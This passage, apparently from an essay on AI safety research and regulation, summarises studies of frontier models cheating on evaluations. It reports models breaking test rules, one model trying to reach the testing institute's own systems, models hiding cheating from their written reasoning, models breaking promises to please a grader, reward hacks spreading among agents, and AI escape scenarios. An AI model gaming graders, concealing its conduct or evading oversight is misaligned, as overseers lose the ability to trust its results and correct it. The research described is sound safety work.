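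The British institute's harder tests gave more worrying results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, describes tests in which models had to break into simulated computers within set rules, and a second AI reviewed everything they did. All five models sometimes tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Staff had set up one task wrongly, which made it impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

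When AISI later asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. They often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. More capable models didn't cheat more often, which suggests to AISI that the rate depends heavily on how a company trains its models.

### Models that work for the grader

A model can also behave well for a bad reason, and counting how often it cheats won't reveal that. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows their intentions will behave the same way as one that only pursues a high score.

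Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training, none of which had been through safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and office memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

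| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept or broke its word mostly according to what it believed the grader wanted, and it often stated this in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues also taught the copies conflicting preferences about trivial matters, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and leaders as training continued. When the documents gave users and leaders conflicting preferences, with no grader involved, the results changed much less. In a separate experiment with an open OpenAI model, training it to cheat raised the average shift toward the grader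 from 33 to 86 points.

This is strong evidence about how one kind of training works, but weaker evidence about products, because the o3 that the public used went through safety training. The invented documents also made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the earlier version broke fewer promises than they had before reading any. But safety training may not solve the problem, because a model that is good at guessing what graders want will also score well on safety tests.

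Rejecting bad work doesn't seem to be enough when many agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, against 2 percent of the others. A company that catches one dishonest agent therefore has to keep the others from seeing what it did.

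### How dangerous this is so far

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe on their own "very low, but not fully negligible." Early the next year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally, which METR reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) analyzed misalignment before any other threat.

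METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was short and relied on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it made no redactions.

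Limited ability becomes a weaker safeguard as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for such progress, based on what it expected from future models.

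### What the wait cost

Google's 2026 paper ends with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. On one reading of the years since 2019, governments handled this sensibly by waiting until general-purpose models existed, since a safety law written in 2019 would have been about household robots and driverless cars. EU lawmakers then agreed on rules for general-purpose models within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

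Even the rules of 2023 have dated quickly. Biden and the California legislature both set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less. If a threshold can miss important models after three years, one written in 2019 would have been of very little use.

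The wide range in Gray Swan's results also supports this side. If one company can get cheating below 1 percent while another is above 50, ordinary effort can fix much of the problem, and a government could ask the companies that are behind to catch up now.

The opposite reading is that governments could have done more to prepare without rules, by paying for research, training people to test models and settling who would be in charge in an emergency. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the Senate in 2023 that reacting to badly specified goals after the fact could be "extremely costly for society." In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what a government would need in various AI emergencies. They judged that existing agencies could partly cope with an attack by people using AI to make a pathogen or break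 into computers. They found much less to rely on if an AI system escaped control, and in some of those scenarios they rated 12 of 13 government powers indispensable. The pilot was small and covered only a fifth of their list, and they treat the numbers as tentative. Still, the result is what one would expect after a decade in which governments planned for misuse and mostly left misalignment to companies.

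Some of the lost work could not have been done earlier. Nobody could have run the o3 experiment in 2019, because it needs a model that understands documents about its own grader. A government willing to pay can also find testing staff quickly, as Britain showed in 2023. A late start is hardest to make up in research on how to detect a wrong objective. Google had no product for this in 2019, the auditors it proposes in 2026 would have no agreed standard for it, and METR doubts that one of the most careful companies can do it reliably. A few more years of public money might not have produced a test for wrong objectives, but this part of the problem was already on the government's own list in 2016.
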